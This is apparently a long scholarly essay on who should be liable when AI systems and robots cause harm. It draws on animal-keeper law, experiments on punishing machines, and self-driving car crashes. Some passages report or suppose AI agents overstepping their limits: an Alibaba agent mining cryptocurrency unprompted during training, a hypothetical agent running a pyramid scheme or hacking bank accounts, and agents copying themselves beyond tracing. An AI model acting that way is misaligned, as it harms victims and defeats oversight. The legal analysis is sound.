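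Danaher is more convincing than his opponents on the question of knowledge, especially now that developers train large models on data instead of writing out their behaviour line by line. But the example of the bull supports his opponents. If nobody thinks it cruel to fit a machine with an off switch, speed limits and a recorder, then the law can demand all three, and the manufacturer is best placed to fit them. Someone harmed by a machine can therefore sue its manufacturer as well as its owner, an option that the victim of an ox never had.

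In *Robots as Products* (2013), the Italian legal scholar Andrea Bertolini argued that robots are things people make for a purpose, even when they learn, so lawyers should start with the manufacturer's product liability and depart from it only for policy reasons. This is a sound starting point when a robot has a provable defect. It helps less when the manufacturer has gone bankrupt, or when a reasonably designed robot hurts someone while working as intended. In those cases, a rule making keepers liable could give the victim a claim that product law does not, and a legal system can have both.

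### Driverless cars as dogs

Duffy and Hopkins (2013), in *Sit, Stay, Drive*, compared driverless cars to dogs. They noted that the law treats both dogs and computers as movable property, yet both can act independently. They concluded that the owner of a driverless car should be strictly liable for the harm it does, and that this would be fair without holding back the technology.

The law on dogs only partly supports proposals to hold owners of driverless cars liable in the same way as dog owners. The proposals fit the American statutes that make owners pay for a dog's first bite, but the traditional common law would have excused the owner of a car with no known dangerous tendency. Control is a more serious difficulty. A dog's owner chooses how to train it and when to keep it on a lead, while the owner of a driverless car can do little except maintain it and decide how often to use it.

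Making owners liable might still influence manufacturers through insurance. Suppose a better sensor costs $50 a year per car and prevents accidents that cost $200 a year per car. Owners cannot design the sensor, but if they are liable, their insurers can charge $200 less for cars that have it, and buyers will prefer those cars. This works only if insurers can tell which cars are safer. With a new model, or one whose software changes every month, they may not have enough accident data to judge. Victims can at least find the owner easily from the car's number plate.

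Kate Darling, a robotics researcher at MIT, makes a looser comparison in her book *The New Breed* (2021). She uses animals mainly to discourage people from comparing robots with humans. She told WIRED that humans domesticated animals "not because they do what we do" but because their skills supplement ours. In an article reposted in *Robots Are More Like Animals Than Humans. Get Over It* (Low, 2021), she accepts that robots differ from animals in ability, scale and impact. Her comparison is a good reason not to treat the robot as the culprit, but it does not settle whether a judge should apply the rule for wild animals or the rule for domestic ones.

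### A fund for the robot, or an employer

Other writers have drawn on the Roman law of slavery. SCL's *Intelligent Agents and Internet Commerce in Ancient Rome* proposed that software agents that make contracts could have a *peculium*, a fund like the one a Roman slave managed. Pagallo applied the idea to robots. Izumo, in *Digital Specific Property of Robots*, also favours it, because he thinks it is too early to make robots legal persons.

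Suppose an owner puts $50,000 into a registered fund for an AI purchasing agent, and the agent mistakenly orders $80,000 of steel. The seller can claim the $50,000 but not the owner's house. A careful seller would have checked the fund before accepting the order. For injuries, a legislature could limit the owner's liability to the fund plus compulsory insurance.

Pagallo stresses that none of this requires the robot to be a legal person. The European Union, for example, made agreements for almost two decades before it had legal personality. Critics fear that owners would use robots as shields and that a fund could be empty by the time a victim claimed. He replies that these are practical questions, which governments can test as Japan has done in special zones for robots. The reply is reasonable for purchasing agents, but a badly injured pedestrian needs the compulsory insurance far more than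 the fund, and it is not clear what the fund adds if there is insurance.

The law professor Anat Lior argued in 2020 that employment law is a better model for AI than the law on any animal. Employers must pay for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employers were careful. This rule suits AI agents that, unlike an ox, take instructions in plain language and act for someone's benefit.

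The employer liability model has two weaknesses that the animal rules lack. First, an employer is liable only if the employee did something wrong, so a court would need a standard for judging the AI system's own conduct. Strict liability for an escaped tiger doesn't require the court to judge the tiger's conduct. Second, employers can escape liability when an employee was pursuing some purpose of his own. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes an Alibaba AI agent that started mining cryptocurrency during training without being prompted to. An employer could argue that this was outside the job, which would make the defence available in just those cases where an AI system's behaviour was most surprising.

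### An Animals Act for AI agents

Krook imagines a user who tells an AI agent to "make me lots of money". The agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people online to run its meetings. The user does not intend a crime, the developer does not foresee one, and the people the agent hires may not know what they are part of. To close such gaps in liability, he suggests rewriting the *Animals Act 1971* for AI agents, with the user as keeper. A user who knew that an agent belonged to a "dangerous species", perhaps because it had no safeguards, would be strictly liable once it got out of control.

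Krook's summary of the Act is wrong in ways that matter to his proposal. He writes that strict liability applies if the animal belongs to a dangerous species and the keeper knows it, and gives the example of a dog known to have attacked people. This merges two separate rules. For a dangerous species, the keeper's knowledge is irrelevant, and dogs do not count as a dangerous species because they are commonly domesticated in Britain. A dog with a record of attacks comes under section 2(2), where the keeper's knowledge does matter. Neither rule requires the animal to have escaped.

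This mistake leads Krook to underrate his own idea. He worries that if an agent had never misbehaved before, its user would not know of any danger and so would not be liable. But the user would be liable anyway if Parliament classed such agents as a dangerous species. Even under section 2(2), *Mirvahedy* made a keeper liable for a first accident if he knew how animals of that kind behave in particular circumstances. Krook expects the risks of AI agents to become common knowledge.

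Another difficulty is that the Act deals only with civil liability. It might make the user in the pyramid scheme repay the investors, but it could not make anyone guilty of a crime, a gap his paper aims to fill.

Parliament would also be unwise to borrow the wording of the *Animals Act 1971*. One appeal judge called section 2(2) "oracular and opaque" and another found its drafting "grotesque", according to Deka Chambers (2021). The Act defines "species" to include "sub-species and variety", so lawyers would soon argue over whether each new version of an AI model was a separate variety.

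### Are the existing rules enough?

Many lawyers see no need for any of these proposals, because courts can already ask whether a robot was a defective product and whether the people who made or used it were careless. Deven Desai and Mark Riedl, cited in *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), argue that existing technical and commercial arrangements already limit much bad behaviour by AI agents, and that responsibility should stay with people and companies. The Tempe crash supports this view, since investigators found plenty of human fault.

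The European Parliament took the opposite position. Its report, quoted by Cofone (2018), claimed that the ordinary rules on liability become insufficient as robots become more autonomous. *Whose Robot Is It Anyway?* also finds that negligence and product liability fit such robots badly, but would supplement those rules instead of replacing them. Krook notes that a developer sued for negligence in England could reply that it followed the accepted practice of its profession, or that a user who deliberately broke through its safeguards was the real cause of the harm. If nobody in the industry knows how to prevent a certain failure, a developer can follow best practice and still release a dangerous system.

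This last problem is central to law professor Gabriel Weil's case for strict liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A negligence claimant normally has to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken. For the most advanced systems, the useful precaution may not have been invented yet, or may be to wait. A developer that has to pay for all the harm has a reason to fund research into new precautions, or to wait, without a court telling it to. Weil proposes that American courts treat developing such systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives. That category derives from *Rylands v Fletcher*, and so partly from the law on biting animals.

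Weil also addresses disasters too large for any company to pay for. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that a system causes $1 trillion of harm, an average of $100 million a year. A company worth $100 billion can lose no more than that, so its average loss from the risk is only $10 million a year, and it would not spend $50 million to remove the danger. Weil proposes awarding extra damages after smaller accidents that reveal the same weakness. If such an accident happens about once in a hundred years of operation, an extra $9 billion each time would add the missing $90 million a year.

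This argument is better than the animal analogy alone because it explains why the developer should pay, instead of assuming that a developer resembles an animal's keeper. But judges would have to estimate the chance of catastrophe, and a court that overestimated it tenfold would overcharge the developer roughly tenfold. Victorian judges quashed most of the large sums that juries imposed on railways, and modern judges may be just as reluctant to award damages beyond the harm in the case before them. American courts also tend not to apply the rule on abnormally dangerous activities to things in common use, much as judges in Burma would not apply strict liability to elephants. Only a few companies train the most advanced AI models, but a great many people use them.

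### Whose first bite?

Any rule that depends on a known danger has to specify whose past injuries count. With a dog, this is obvious. But suppose one model controls a million household robots, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of injuring someone in any year. About ten people would be hurt each year, or a hundred in ten years. Assume that accidents happen at random, that the company hears about each one immediately, and that the law excuses a first injury, as it might a dog's first bite.

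| What is allowed one free bite | Victims who get nothing, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Each copy | About 100 |
| Each version, with a new one every month | About 68 |
| Each version, with a new one every year | About 10 |
| The whole line | 1 |

If each copy had its own record, the rule would protect almost nobody. On average, robots would injure about 1,250 people over 125 years before any one robot injured a second person. If each monthly version had its own record, about 52 of the 120 versions would hurt no one, and the first victim of each of the other 68 would get nothing.

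The reasoning behind the one-bite rule supports counting accidents across all copies of a model. An owner learned something about a dog from its bite, but little about the neighbour's dog, because dogs differ. Copies of a model start out the same, so an accident with one robot is evidence about every robot running a copy, including those that have never hurt anyone.

Copies can diverge, though. Arbel and colleagues explain that an AI agent's goals depend on its users' instructions and its accumulated memories as well as its training. If a robot dropped someone because a care home had switched off its weight limit, the accident would show little about robots whose limits still work. A court should therefore ask what caused the accident and count the accident against every copy that shares the cause. English judges similarly looked at one habit in the case of the bull that ran at anything red.

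Krook finds a related dilemma in punishing AI systems. If the authorities punish one instance, the user can open a new chat and carry on, but if they punish the whole model, the penalty also falls on instances that did nothing wrong. Compensation avoids much of this dilemma because a company pays, which leaves no copy of the model worse off.

Counting across the whole line also has the odd result that the rule would treat companies with equally dangerous robots very differently, depending on how many robots they have. The million robots would use up their free bite in about five weeks on average, and from then on the company would be in almost the same position as the keeper of a tiger. A competitor with a thousand such robots would go about a hundred years before its first injury.

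The number of injuries is also a poor measure of vice. If robots injure ten people a year in work where human carers would have injured fifty, they prevent forty injuries, yet their record is worse than any dog's. Past injuries can show that the company knew of a danger, but judging whether the robots are unusually dangerous requires comparing their injury rate with that of the alternatives. Strict liability does not depend on the number of past injuries.

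Someone must also warn users. The developer may receive reports from every home, but a user in Leeds will not know about an accident in Lyon. A regulator could publish a notice about a model, much as the ward authorities in Eshnunna warned the owners of oxen. From that date, every keeper of a copy would count as having been warned.

### A retrained model's record

The rabbis allowed an ox with a record of causing harm to be classed as harmless again after a few days without incident or a test of its temper. A developer that has retrained a model after an accident could similarly offer a period without accidents or the results of a test as evidence.

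If every update cleared the record, developers could gain by updating often, as the figures for monthly and yearly versions show, even if the updates fixed nothing. But a developer that had fixed a fault would remain liable as though it had not if updates never cleared the record, although it would have fewer victims to pay. The best compromise is probably to clear the record only for faults the developer has fixed. The developer should have to prove the fix because it has the training data and test results.

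Waiting to see whether a new model still injures people takes longer than it did with oxen. In the example, the old model would have injured about three people on average in sixteen weeks, with only a 5% chance of injuring nobody. If the new model runs all million robots for sixteen weeks without an injury, that is fairly good evidence that it is safer. But a company that releases a version every month would have replaced it three times by then, and a company with only a thousand robots would have to wait about three hundred years. Small developers would therefore have to rely on tests, which can miss the fault that caused an accident in someone's kitchen.

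Retraining can also make an AI system's safety record less informative. Ten years without an incident are evidence that a dog is safe because it is still the same dog, but they are much weaker evidence that a car is safe if its maker replaced its driving software last night. Pagallo wrote in 2018 that it was far from clear whether learning or updates could create a defect in a product under European law. The EU's 2024 product liability directive partly settles this by keeping manufacturers responsible for defects that come from updates under their control.

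A user who refuses an update that fixes a known fault is like the owner in Eshnunna who was warned about his leaning wall. It would be fair to make him share the liability if the update was easy to install and he understood its purpose. His refusal is more reasonable if the update would also have disabled something he relied on.

### Who keeps an AI system?

At Savigny, nobody doubted which animal had killed the boy or who owned it. Arbel and colleagues imagine a case in which neither the culprit nor its owner is known. A user lets an AI agent speed up his home internet. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of small, free models. Months later, federal agents tell the user that his network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The small models no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the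 connection.

They use "thin" identity to mean tracing each of an AI agent's acts to a person, and point out that any user or developer who might be liable would prefer that nobody could trace the agent. Their solution is a new kind of company, run by AI systems but owned by identifiable people. Simpler solutions are possible, such as requiring agents to carry something like a number plate.

Tracing the act still leaves several people who might be the keeper.

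| Person | What they control | What they often cannot know |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, updates and built-in limits | What each customer will use the system for |
| Deployer | The job, the tools and the local safeguards | How the developer trained the model |
| User | The instructions | Most of the steps the system takes |
| Downloader of open weights | Almost everything about that copy | What the training data contained |

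Open weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, which some developers publish for anyone to download and run.

Krook's choice of the user is convenient because the user sets the agent going, but under the test in the *Animals Act 1971*, the keeper would normally be the developer, or a deployer that runs its own copy. A keeper owns or possesses the animal. Most users of commercial AI systems do neither, because the model runs on computers that the developer or its suppliers control. The user sends the model requests, rather like someone who pays to ride a horse at a riding school.

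Possession may not be the right test for software, however. Suppose a care company uses a developer's model in a robot that lifts patients, and the robot drops one. If the model misjudged the patient's weight, the developer was best placed to prevent the accident. If the care company had disabled a safety limit, it was best placed to do so. If a relative ordered the robot to lift the patient against clear warnings, the relative bears much of the responsibility. The patient is unlikely to know which of these happened, and the defendants probably own the logs needed to find out.

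The Act allows an animal to have more than one keeper, and the same approach would help here. Say the injury costs $1 million and the relative has $20,000. If the relative is the only keeper, the patient recovers 2% of the loss. If the developer and the care company are keepers too, the patient can collect the full amount from either and leave them to argue about their shares. The two companies can also agree on their shares in advance by contract, which the patient could not have done. However, developers would sometimes pay first for other people's recklessness and recover little of the money afterwards, so they would raise their prices or refuse risky customers.

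It is harder to decide who counts as the keeper of a model with open weights. Someone who abandons a dog remains its keeper until another person takes it on, according to Exchange Chambers' *Claims under the Animals Act 1971 and how to defeat them*. By analogy, the developer of a published model stops being the keeper of a copy once somebody downloads it. That seems fair if the downloader caused the harm by removing the safeguards, but less fair if the model was faulty from the start. It also leaves the victim with nothing if the downloader is anonymous. Krook quotes Jonathan Zittrain's comparison of untraceable agents to "space junk", satellites that people launch and then forget.

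One could object that the developer knew strangers might strip out the safeguards and that it could never recall the model. British law takes a similar view of pit bulls, which nobody may give away. But unlimited liability for whatever strangers do with a free download would probably end the release of open models, including those that researchers and small companies use harmlessly. A middle course is to hold the developer liable for dangers already in the published model and the downloader for those they added. A court would then have to separate the two kinds of danger. Unlike with a dog, it could perhaps do so by running the original model many times in the same situation.

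Roman law avoided some of these questions by letting the victim sue whoever owned the animal at the time of the lawsuit. This works badly for AI because a model, unlike a mule, can be copied. If liability followed the model and 50,000 people had downloaded it, all of them would be liable for one accident, including those who had nothing to do with it. If liability followed only the copy that did the harm, the person running it could delete the file and download another for free. Roman law also ended the claim if the animal died early enough, and a similar rule for AI would give people a reason to delete the evidence.

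Surrendering the AI to the victim would work no better. A Roman victim who received a mule could sell it or put it to work, but a copy of a freely available model would be worth nothing to a victim today. The exclusive rights to a leading commercial model might be worth billions of dollars, so surrendering them after a minor accident would be far too harsh, and the developer would always choose to pay damages instead.

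The Roman rule is more useful for a single thing that keeps its identity. A delivery robot or a car has a serial number and a resale value, and a public register could list any claim attached to it for buyers to check. The rule could also help when, after an accident, a developer sells a model outright with the business that runs it, and then spends the money or shuts down. If the claim followed the model, the buyer would have to pay the victims, and would insist on a lower price or a guarantee from the seller, as Roman buyers of oxen did.

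## Experiments on the wish to punish animals and machines

Making a keeper pay may compensate a victim without satisfying people who want a wrongdoer punished. Danaher's *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) argues that robots will make this problem common. He thinks strict liability or insurance funds could handle most of the compensation. The harder problem is the *retribution gap*, where people look for a culpable wrongdoer to punish and there isn't one.

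The moral half of Danaher's argument is that a robot lacks the capacities that make someone blameworthy, and that its maker deserves punishment only for intending the harm or for being reckless or grossly negligent. If the robot acts independently enough, the maker may meet none of these conditions, depending on the case.

The other half of Danaher's argument is psychological, so experiments can test it. He claims that people who see harm want to find someone who deserves to suffer for it, and that they will direct this wish at robots or the companies behind them. He relies partly on research by Kevin Carlsmith and John Darley, who found that people choose punishments according to how blameworthy the offender was, with little regard for deterrence.

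### A shark that killed a girl

Goodwin and Benforado (2015) point out in *Judging the Goring Ox* that a preference for punishing the most serious crimes most heavily doesn't show that people want retribution, because someone who only wants to deter crime also has good reason to prefer this. In their first study, 121 Americans rated how much various facts about a crime should matter, once for retribution and once for deterrence. The severity of the harm scored 4.43 out of 5 for retribution and 4.46 for deterrence.

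The researchers solved this by asking about animals. Killing one shark cannot frighten the others, and people know this. Asked whether it would, 204 people gave an average answer of 1.46 on a scale from 1 to 9. Two motives remain for killing the shark: retribution and *incapacitation*, which means making sure that this shark cannot attack again.

In the second study, 253 Americans each read about four attacks, by a shark, a bull, a pit bull and a man who set off a small bomb in a subway station. One attack killed a ten-year-old girl, one a 53-year-old homeless man and one a German shepherd, while the fourth only damaged property. Participants most wanted an animal dead when it had killed the girl, although a shark that can kill a girl is no more dangerous than one that can kill a grown man. Some participants did rate the girl's killer as more dangerous, but the victim still made a difference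 after the researchers adjusted for those ratings. On a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect relation), the link was 0.33 for the bull, 0.18 for the shark, 0.16 for the pit bull and 0.22 for the bomber.

The third study tested whether it matters which shark dies. The researchers told 153 students that the authorities had hunted down and killed a shark after a fatal attack. In one version, this was the shark that had attacked, and in the other, a very similar shark that had killed nobody. Students rated from 1 to 9 how much the dead shark had deserved to die.

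| Shark that the authorities killed | After Melissa's death | After the death of Rocky, a Rottweiler |
|---|---|---|
| The killer | 4.14 | 3.14 |
| The lookalike | 1.82 | 1.57 |

The students cared a lot about the difference, even after the researchers adjusted for how dangerous the students thought each shark was. Someone who only wanted safer beaches would have had little reason to care about it.

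The last two studies removed safety as a reason to punish the shark by telling participants that the authorities would kill it in any case. Participants said how painful its death should be and how much of a scarce anaesthetic it should get. In the first, with 407 people, the average score for pain was 2.75 out of 9 for Melissa's killer and 1.74 for a lookalike, a difference of 0.63 standard deviations. If the answers followed a bell curve, a random person judging the killer would choose more pain than a random person judging the lookalike about two times in three. In the final study, 500 people read that a shark had killed either Melissa or Dale, a man who had secretly abused children. The average scores were 2.89 for Melissa's killer and 2.08 for Dale's, a difference of 0.49 standard deviations. In both studies, participants' ratings of revenge, amends and blame statistically explained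 the difference, while their ratings of danger did not.

But the wish to punish was weak. In the last three studies, every average score for the sharks was below the midpoint of the scale, and the scores for pain were close to the bottom. Goodwin and Benforado describe the feeling as fairly widespread but possibly low-level. They also consider whether people were merely expressing sympathy for the victim. Sympathy could explain the difference between Melissa and Dale, but not the difference between the killer and the lookalike, because Melissa died in both versions.

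It is harder to rule out that people pitied the innocent shark more than they wanted to hurt the guilty one, because the researchers did not include a neutral case, such as a sick shark, for comparison. They also asked about revenge before pain, which may have suggested the idea to participants. Even so, participants treated what a shark had done as relevant to what it deserved, though presumably few of them thought sharks know right from wrong. This fits the view that courts hanged pigs to satisfy outrage over dead children, but modern Americans' responses are weak evidence of what people in Burgundy felt at the time.

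Drawing on the research in Exel Magazine's *The Allure of Punishment* (2012), Benforado had already suggested that if people direct retribution even at beings that cannot deserve it, that may be a reason to hesitate before making the law more retributive.

### Wanting a punishment that will not work

*The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Lima, Cha and colleagues, 2021) examines the wish to punish machines. The researchers gave 3,315 Americans a short story in which an AI program, a robot or a human caused harm in medicine or war, either alone or under human supervision. Participants then gave ratings from 0 to 3.

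| Average rating | AI program or robot | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible for the harm | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| Should be punished | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| Aware of its actions | 0.54 | 1.92 |

People were divided about punishing machines, though the average doesn't show it. Their answers varied more than if they had been spread evenly over the four options, so many people must have chosen one end of the scale or the other. A substantial number wanted no punishment.

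Participants also rated, from −2 to 2, what they thought punishing a machine would achieve. On average they doubted that it would achieve retribution (−0.89) or deter the machine (−0.75), but thought the machine could learn from its wrongdoing (0.55). They opposed letting machines own assets (−0.96), which a machine would need to pay damages, and giving machines physical independence (−0.55), which Lima and colleagues regard as a precondition for criminal punishment.

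Lima and colleagues conclude that people want machines punished, although they expect the punishment to fail and reject what it would require. Different people hold some of these conflicting views, since participants who expected punishment to deter machines also tended to want more of it (a correlation of 0.34). But most participants wanted some punishment regardless. The researchers suggest that people may really want machines to be reformed, but their data count against this, because the belief that machines could learn from their mistakes had almost no connection with the wish to punish them (a correlation of −0.02).

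The comparison with humans is less reliable than the table suggests. Participants who read about a machine began with the questions about whether punishing machines works, which those who read about a human skipped. Thinking about those obstacles may have lowered the scores for machines. Not many participants can have seen the machine as the only culprit, because they also wanted to punish the people and companies connected with it, such as its manufacturer and supervisor.

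Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, warn of a *satisfaction gap*, in which the legal response to a harmful AI system leaves victims and the public dissatisfied. This can happen even where Danaher's retribution gap does not. If a court jails a reckless developer, someone who deserved punishment has received it, but a victim who wanted the AI system itself punished may still feel cheated.

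Ungless and colleagues complain mainly about how little is known about the wish to punish AI. Many researchers have measured whether people blame AI, but Ungless and colleagues found very few who had directly measured whether people want it punished, and they credit Lima's team with starting that work. Nobody has established, for example, whether the public would regard deleting a program as a punishment. Ungless and colleagues also ask who "the accused" would be when an AI system exists in several versions. The shark experiments make this question more interesting, because a second copy of a model is far more like the one that did the harm than a lookalike shark could be. People might be satisfied when a company deletes the copy that did the harm, or they might see no point in deleting it while identical copies are still running.

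Critics doubt such gaps matter much. Lima and colleagues report that the philosopher Steven Kraaijeveld argues that people can control their retributive feelings, and that Henrik Skaug Sætra argues that a conflict between those feelings and the law is dangerous only if it destabilises institutions. In these arguments, neither critic denies that people have the feelings.

### Blaming the car or the driver

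In an earlier experiment, reported in *The Mind in the Machine*, Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014) put 100 people in a driving simulator. Some drove an ordinary car, some used a car that could control its own steering and speed, and some used the same self-driving car with a woman's voice and the name Iris. Another vehicle then hit them in a practically unavoidable crash that was clearly the other driver's fault. Participants blamed both self-driving cars more than the ordinary one, with effect sizes of 1.29 for the nameless version and 0.85 for Iris. They blamed Iris less than the nameless car (effect size 0.44), perhaps because Iris seemed more competent to them.

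The blame score combined six ratings: three of how responsible the car, its designers and the company were, one of whether the car should be destroyed, and two of whether its engineer and the company should be punished. Ungless and colleagues object that this mixes up blame with a wish to punish. The combined score also cannot show how many people wanted the car destroyed, or whether they wanted to punish it or to remove a hazard. The same uncertainty surrounds the stoning of the ox in Exodus.

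Whether people blame the human or the machine more depends on how researchers make the comparison. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) summarises two results that seem to conflict. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) found that when a human and an automated driver shared control of a car and both made mistakes, people blamed the automated driver less. Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones across the situations they tested. Both results could be right if people blame a machine less when they can also blame a human who made a mistake.

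*The Double Standard of Ownership* reports experiments in which participants never blamed property that can act for itself more than they blamed its owner. The paper notes, however, that self-driving cars often get more blame than human drivers do for similar accidents. The experimental results are mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to apply keeper's liability to AI, since the public may be willing to hold owners responsible for what their AI does.

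### An AI agent that robs banks

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports experiments using a story much like Krook's example of the user who asks for lots of money. In the experiments' story, an AI agent gets the money by hacking bank accounts. The researchers varied who chose the crime, then swapped the roles so that an AI system gave the instructions and a human carried them out. British and American participants rated each party's blame separately, from 0 to 100.

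| What happened | Blame for the AI | Blame for the human |
|---|---|---|
| User told the AI to hack accounts | 47 | 87 |
| User asked for money, and the AI chose hacking | 74 | 50 |
| AI decided by itself to seek money and hack accounts | 73 | 49 |
| AI told a human to hack accounts | 57 | 87 |
| AI asked for money, and a human chose hacking | 26 | 94 |

About 160 people judged the first three versions, and another 160 judged the last two. An AI agent that obeyed a criminal order received about half as much blame as a human who did so. Carro and Lagnado think this is because people see the human as free to refuse. When the AI agent chose the method, it received more blame than its user. Whether the agent had also chosen the goal made almost no difference.

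The user who only asked for money still scored 50, so participants did not treat him as innocent. But Krook suggests making the user alone the keeper, and that rule would put the whole cost on the person participants blamed less.

Another version of the story added a developer that had skipped the security tests. This lowered the ratings for the user but hardly changed those for the AI agent, and participants thought the developer had contributed about as much to the harm as the agent had. Blaming the AI agent therefore did not lead participants to excuse the developer. But the developer's fault was obvious in this story, and participants might have been more lenient towards one that had tested its product properly.

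### Where the blame goes in court

In a real case, jurors cannot assign fault to an AI system, because it is not a legal person. If they blame it anyway, they have to assign that blame to someone else. Nguyen and colleagues studied who receives it by asking 199 American mock jurors to judge two of four cases each. In one case, scammers used a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping. In another, an AI system deleted a business's data. The jurors first divided the fault among the AI system, its user, the company that deployed it and the victim. The researchers then told them that the AI system could not bear fault and asked them to divide it again among the other three.

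Of the 190 people who passed the comprehension checks in both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI system some fault at least once. Whether they did so had little to do with whether they thought AI has a mind. Its correlations with how far they thought the AI systems they use can plan (0.12) or feel (0.11) were too weak to distinguish from zero.

In a case about a leaked manuscript, three jurors each first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. They then dealt with the AI system's 15% very differently. The table's final column is based on the assumptions that the loss was $100,000 and that a rule reduces the victim's compensation by his share of the fault.

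| Juror's second answer | Victim | Company | User | Victim can recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company takes all the AI system's fault | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 |
| Everyone's share grows in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 |
| Victim and user take more, company less | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 |

In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI system (73%), some of its fault moved to the victim or the user. That figure counts the second juror in the table, who scaled up everyone's share in proportion, as courts often do when one wrongdoer cannot pay. On the stricter test, which allows for scaling, blame moved to the victim or user in 26 of 95 answers (27%). The victim took more than a proportional share in 13 of those 26, or about one in thirty of all the answers in the experiment. Some of these changes may also be noise, because the researchers did not ask a comparison group to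 divide the fault twice with the AI system on the list both times.

The possibility still deserves attention, because other research shows that people readily find fault with users. Participants in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025) criticised people in the scenarios for continuing to argue with a badly behaved AI system when they could have walked away or switched to another. Nguyen and colleagues propose making every careless deployer or user liable for the victim's whole recoverable loss, which would help a victim if the user could not pay, but not if the jury blamed the victim instead of the AI system.

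### From survey answers to verdicts and votes

Most of these participants were Americans or Britons who read short stories online for a small payment. Lima and colleagues got similar results when they repeated their study with a representative sample of 244 people, so the choice of website is probably not the main problem. The stories are a bigger problem because they state who did what, which the parties often dispute after a real accident. Participants also don't face a bereaved family, which may be one reason their wish to punish was so mild.

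People's statements about blame do not reliably predict what they will do. Ungless and colleagues describe an experiment by Richard Ferdig and Punya Mishra in which a computer program gave people an unfair share of some money. Participants gave up part of their own reward to reduce the computer's, although they later recognised that money meant nothing to it. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants could punish people who had acted selfishly after taking advice. The stakes were points that participants later exchanged for money. They punished equally whether the advice came from a human or an AI system, even though they judged responsibility differently in the two cases.

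Goodwin and Benforado cite some evidence from real courts. Edward Glaeser and Bruce Sacerdote found that American sentences for homicide varied with the characteristics of the victim, much as the ratings of the sharks did. But prosecutors may work harder for some victims than for others, so the sentences do not prove that judges and jurors felt more retributive.

The experiment by Nguyen and colleagues comes closest to a trial, because mock jurors set percentages of fault and, in the last round, saw what these meant in dollars. But each decided alone after reading one paragraph, without hearing from lawyers. They may also have been more obedient than real juries. Some learned of a rule under which a small change in the percentages, across a threshold, could decide whether the victim got paid. Only 10 of their 258 answers (3.9%) crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 (2.3%) among those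 who had not heard of the rule. By contrast, Eli Best and John Donohue found that real juries were less likely to put more than half the fault on a victim in states where doing so would deny him any compensation. The states may differ in other ways, but the result suggests that real jurors sometimes adjust their findings to get the outcome they want.

The evidence on voting is even weaker, because none of these experiments linked people's answers to how they vote. The bans on pit bulls and XL Bullies show that politicians respond to horrifying attacks, but a person who wants an AI system punished might support a ban, the prosecution of an executive or neither. Lima and colleagues suggest testing whether punishing the manufacturer reduces the wish to punish the machine. If it does, prosecutors could close most of the satisfaction gap under existing laws, at least when a company has done something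 wrong.

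## Deaths and injuries involving automated vehicles, 2018 to 2026

The first time a self-driving car killed a pedestrian, prosecutors decided not to charge the company that built the car's driving system and instead charged the employee in the driver's seat.

### The safety driver in Tempe

Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Local prosecutors had a possible conflict of interest, so prosecutors from another Arizona county reviewed the evidence. In 2019 they found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", according to Wamsley's *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, said the finding did not exonerate Uber and revealed little about how the law would treat future cases.

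In September 2020 prosecutors charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The authorities said she had been streaming a television show. Her lawyers said the show was playing on a different phone and that she was looking at a messaging program that Uber employees used for work.

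Her lawyer also argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had cut its crews from two people to one less than five months before the crash, while its competitor Cruise still used two. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. That describes her duty fairly, but people are bad at watching a machine that rarely needs their help, and Uber had made her attention the main protection against a fatal mistake. Only the operator was prosecuted in Arizona, whereas the jury at the Harrow railway inquest in 1840 blamed both a train driver and his directors.

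Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash. Her husband and daughter also sued the city of Tempe over a brick path that they said encouraged people to cross there. The city removed the path. Uber took more than ninety test cars off Arizona's roads, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, and the governor banned the company from testing there. Uber also rewrote its software and told investigators that the new version would have recognised Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

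Prosecutors also charged a Tesla driver with manslaughter. In December 2019 his car ran a red light in California while on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and killed two people in another car. NHPR describes the case as probably the first felony prosecution of a driver using such a system.

### Cruise and the second movement

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over her. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side collision, after which it was programmed to pull over, so the car set off again and dragged her about twenty feet. She survived with serious injuries, and the human driver fled.

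Cruise could reasonably blame that driver for the first impact, but not for the dragging or for what Cruise told officials about it. Employees played officials a video of the crash over an unreliable internet connection and did not mention that the car had moved again. Cruise also left this out of a written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for car safety. On 24 October California suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 cars to change how they responded after a crash. Its chief executive resigned in November.

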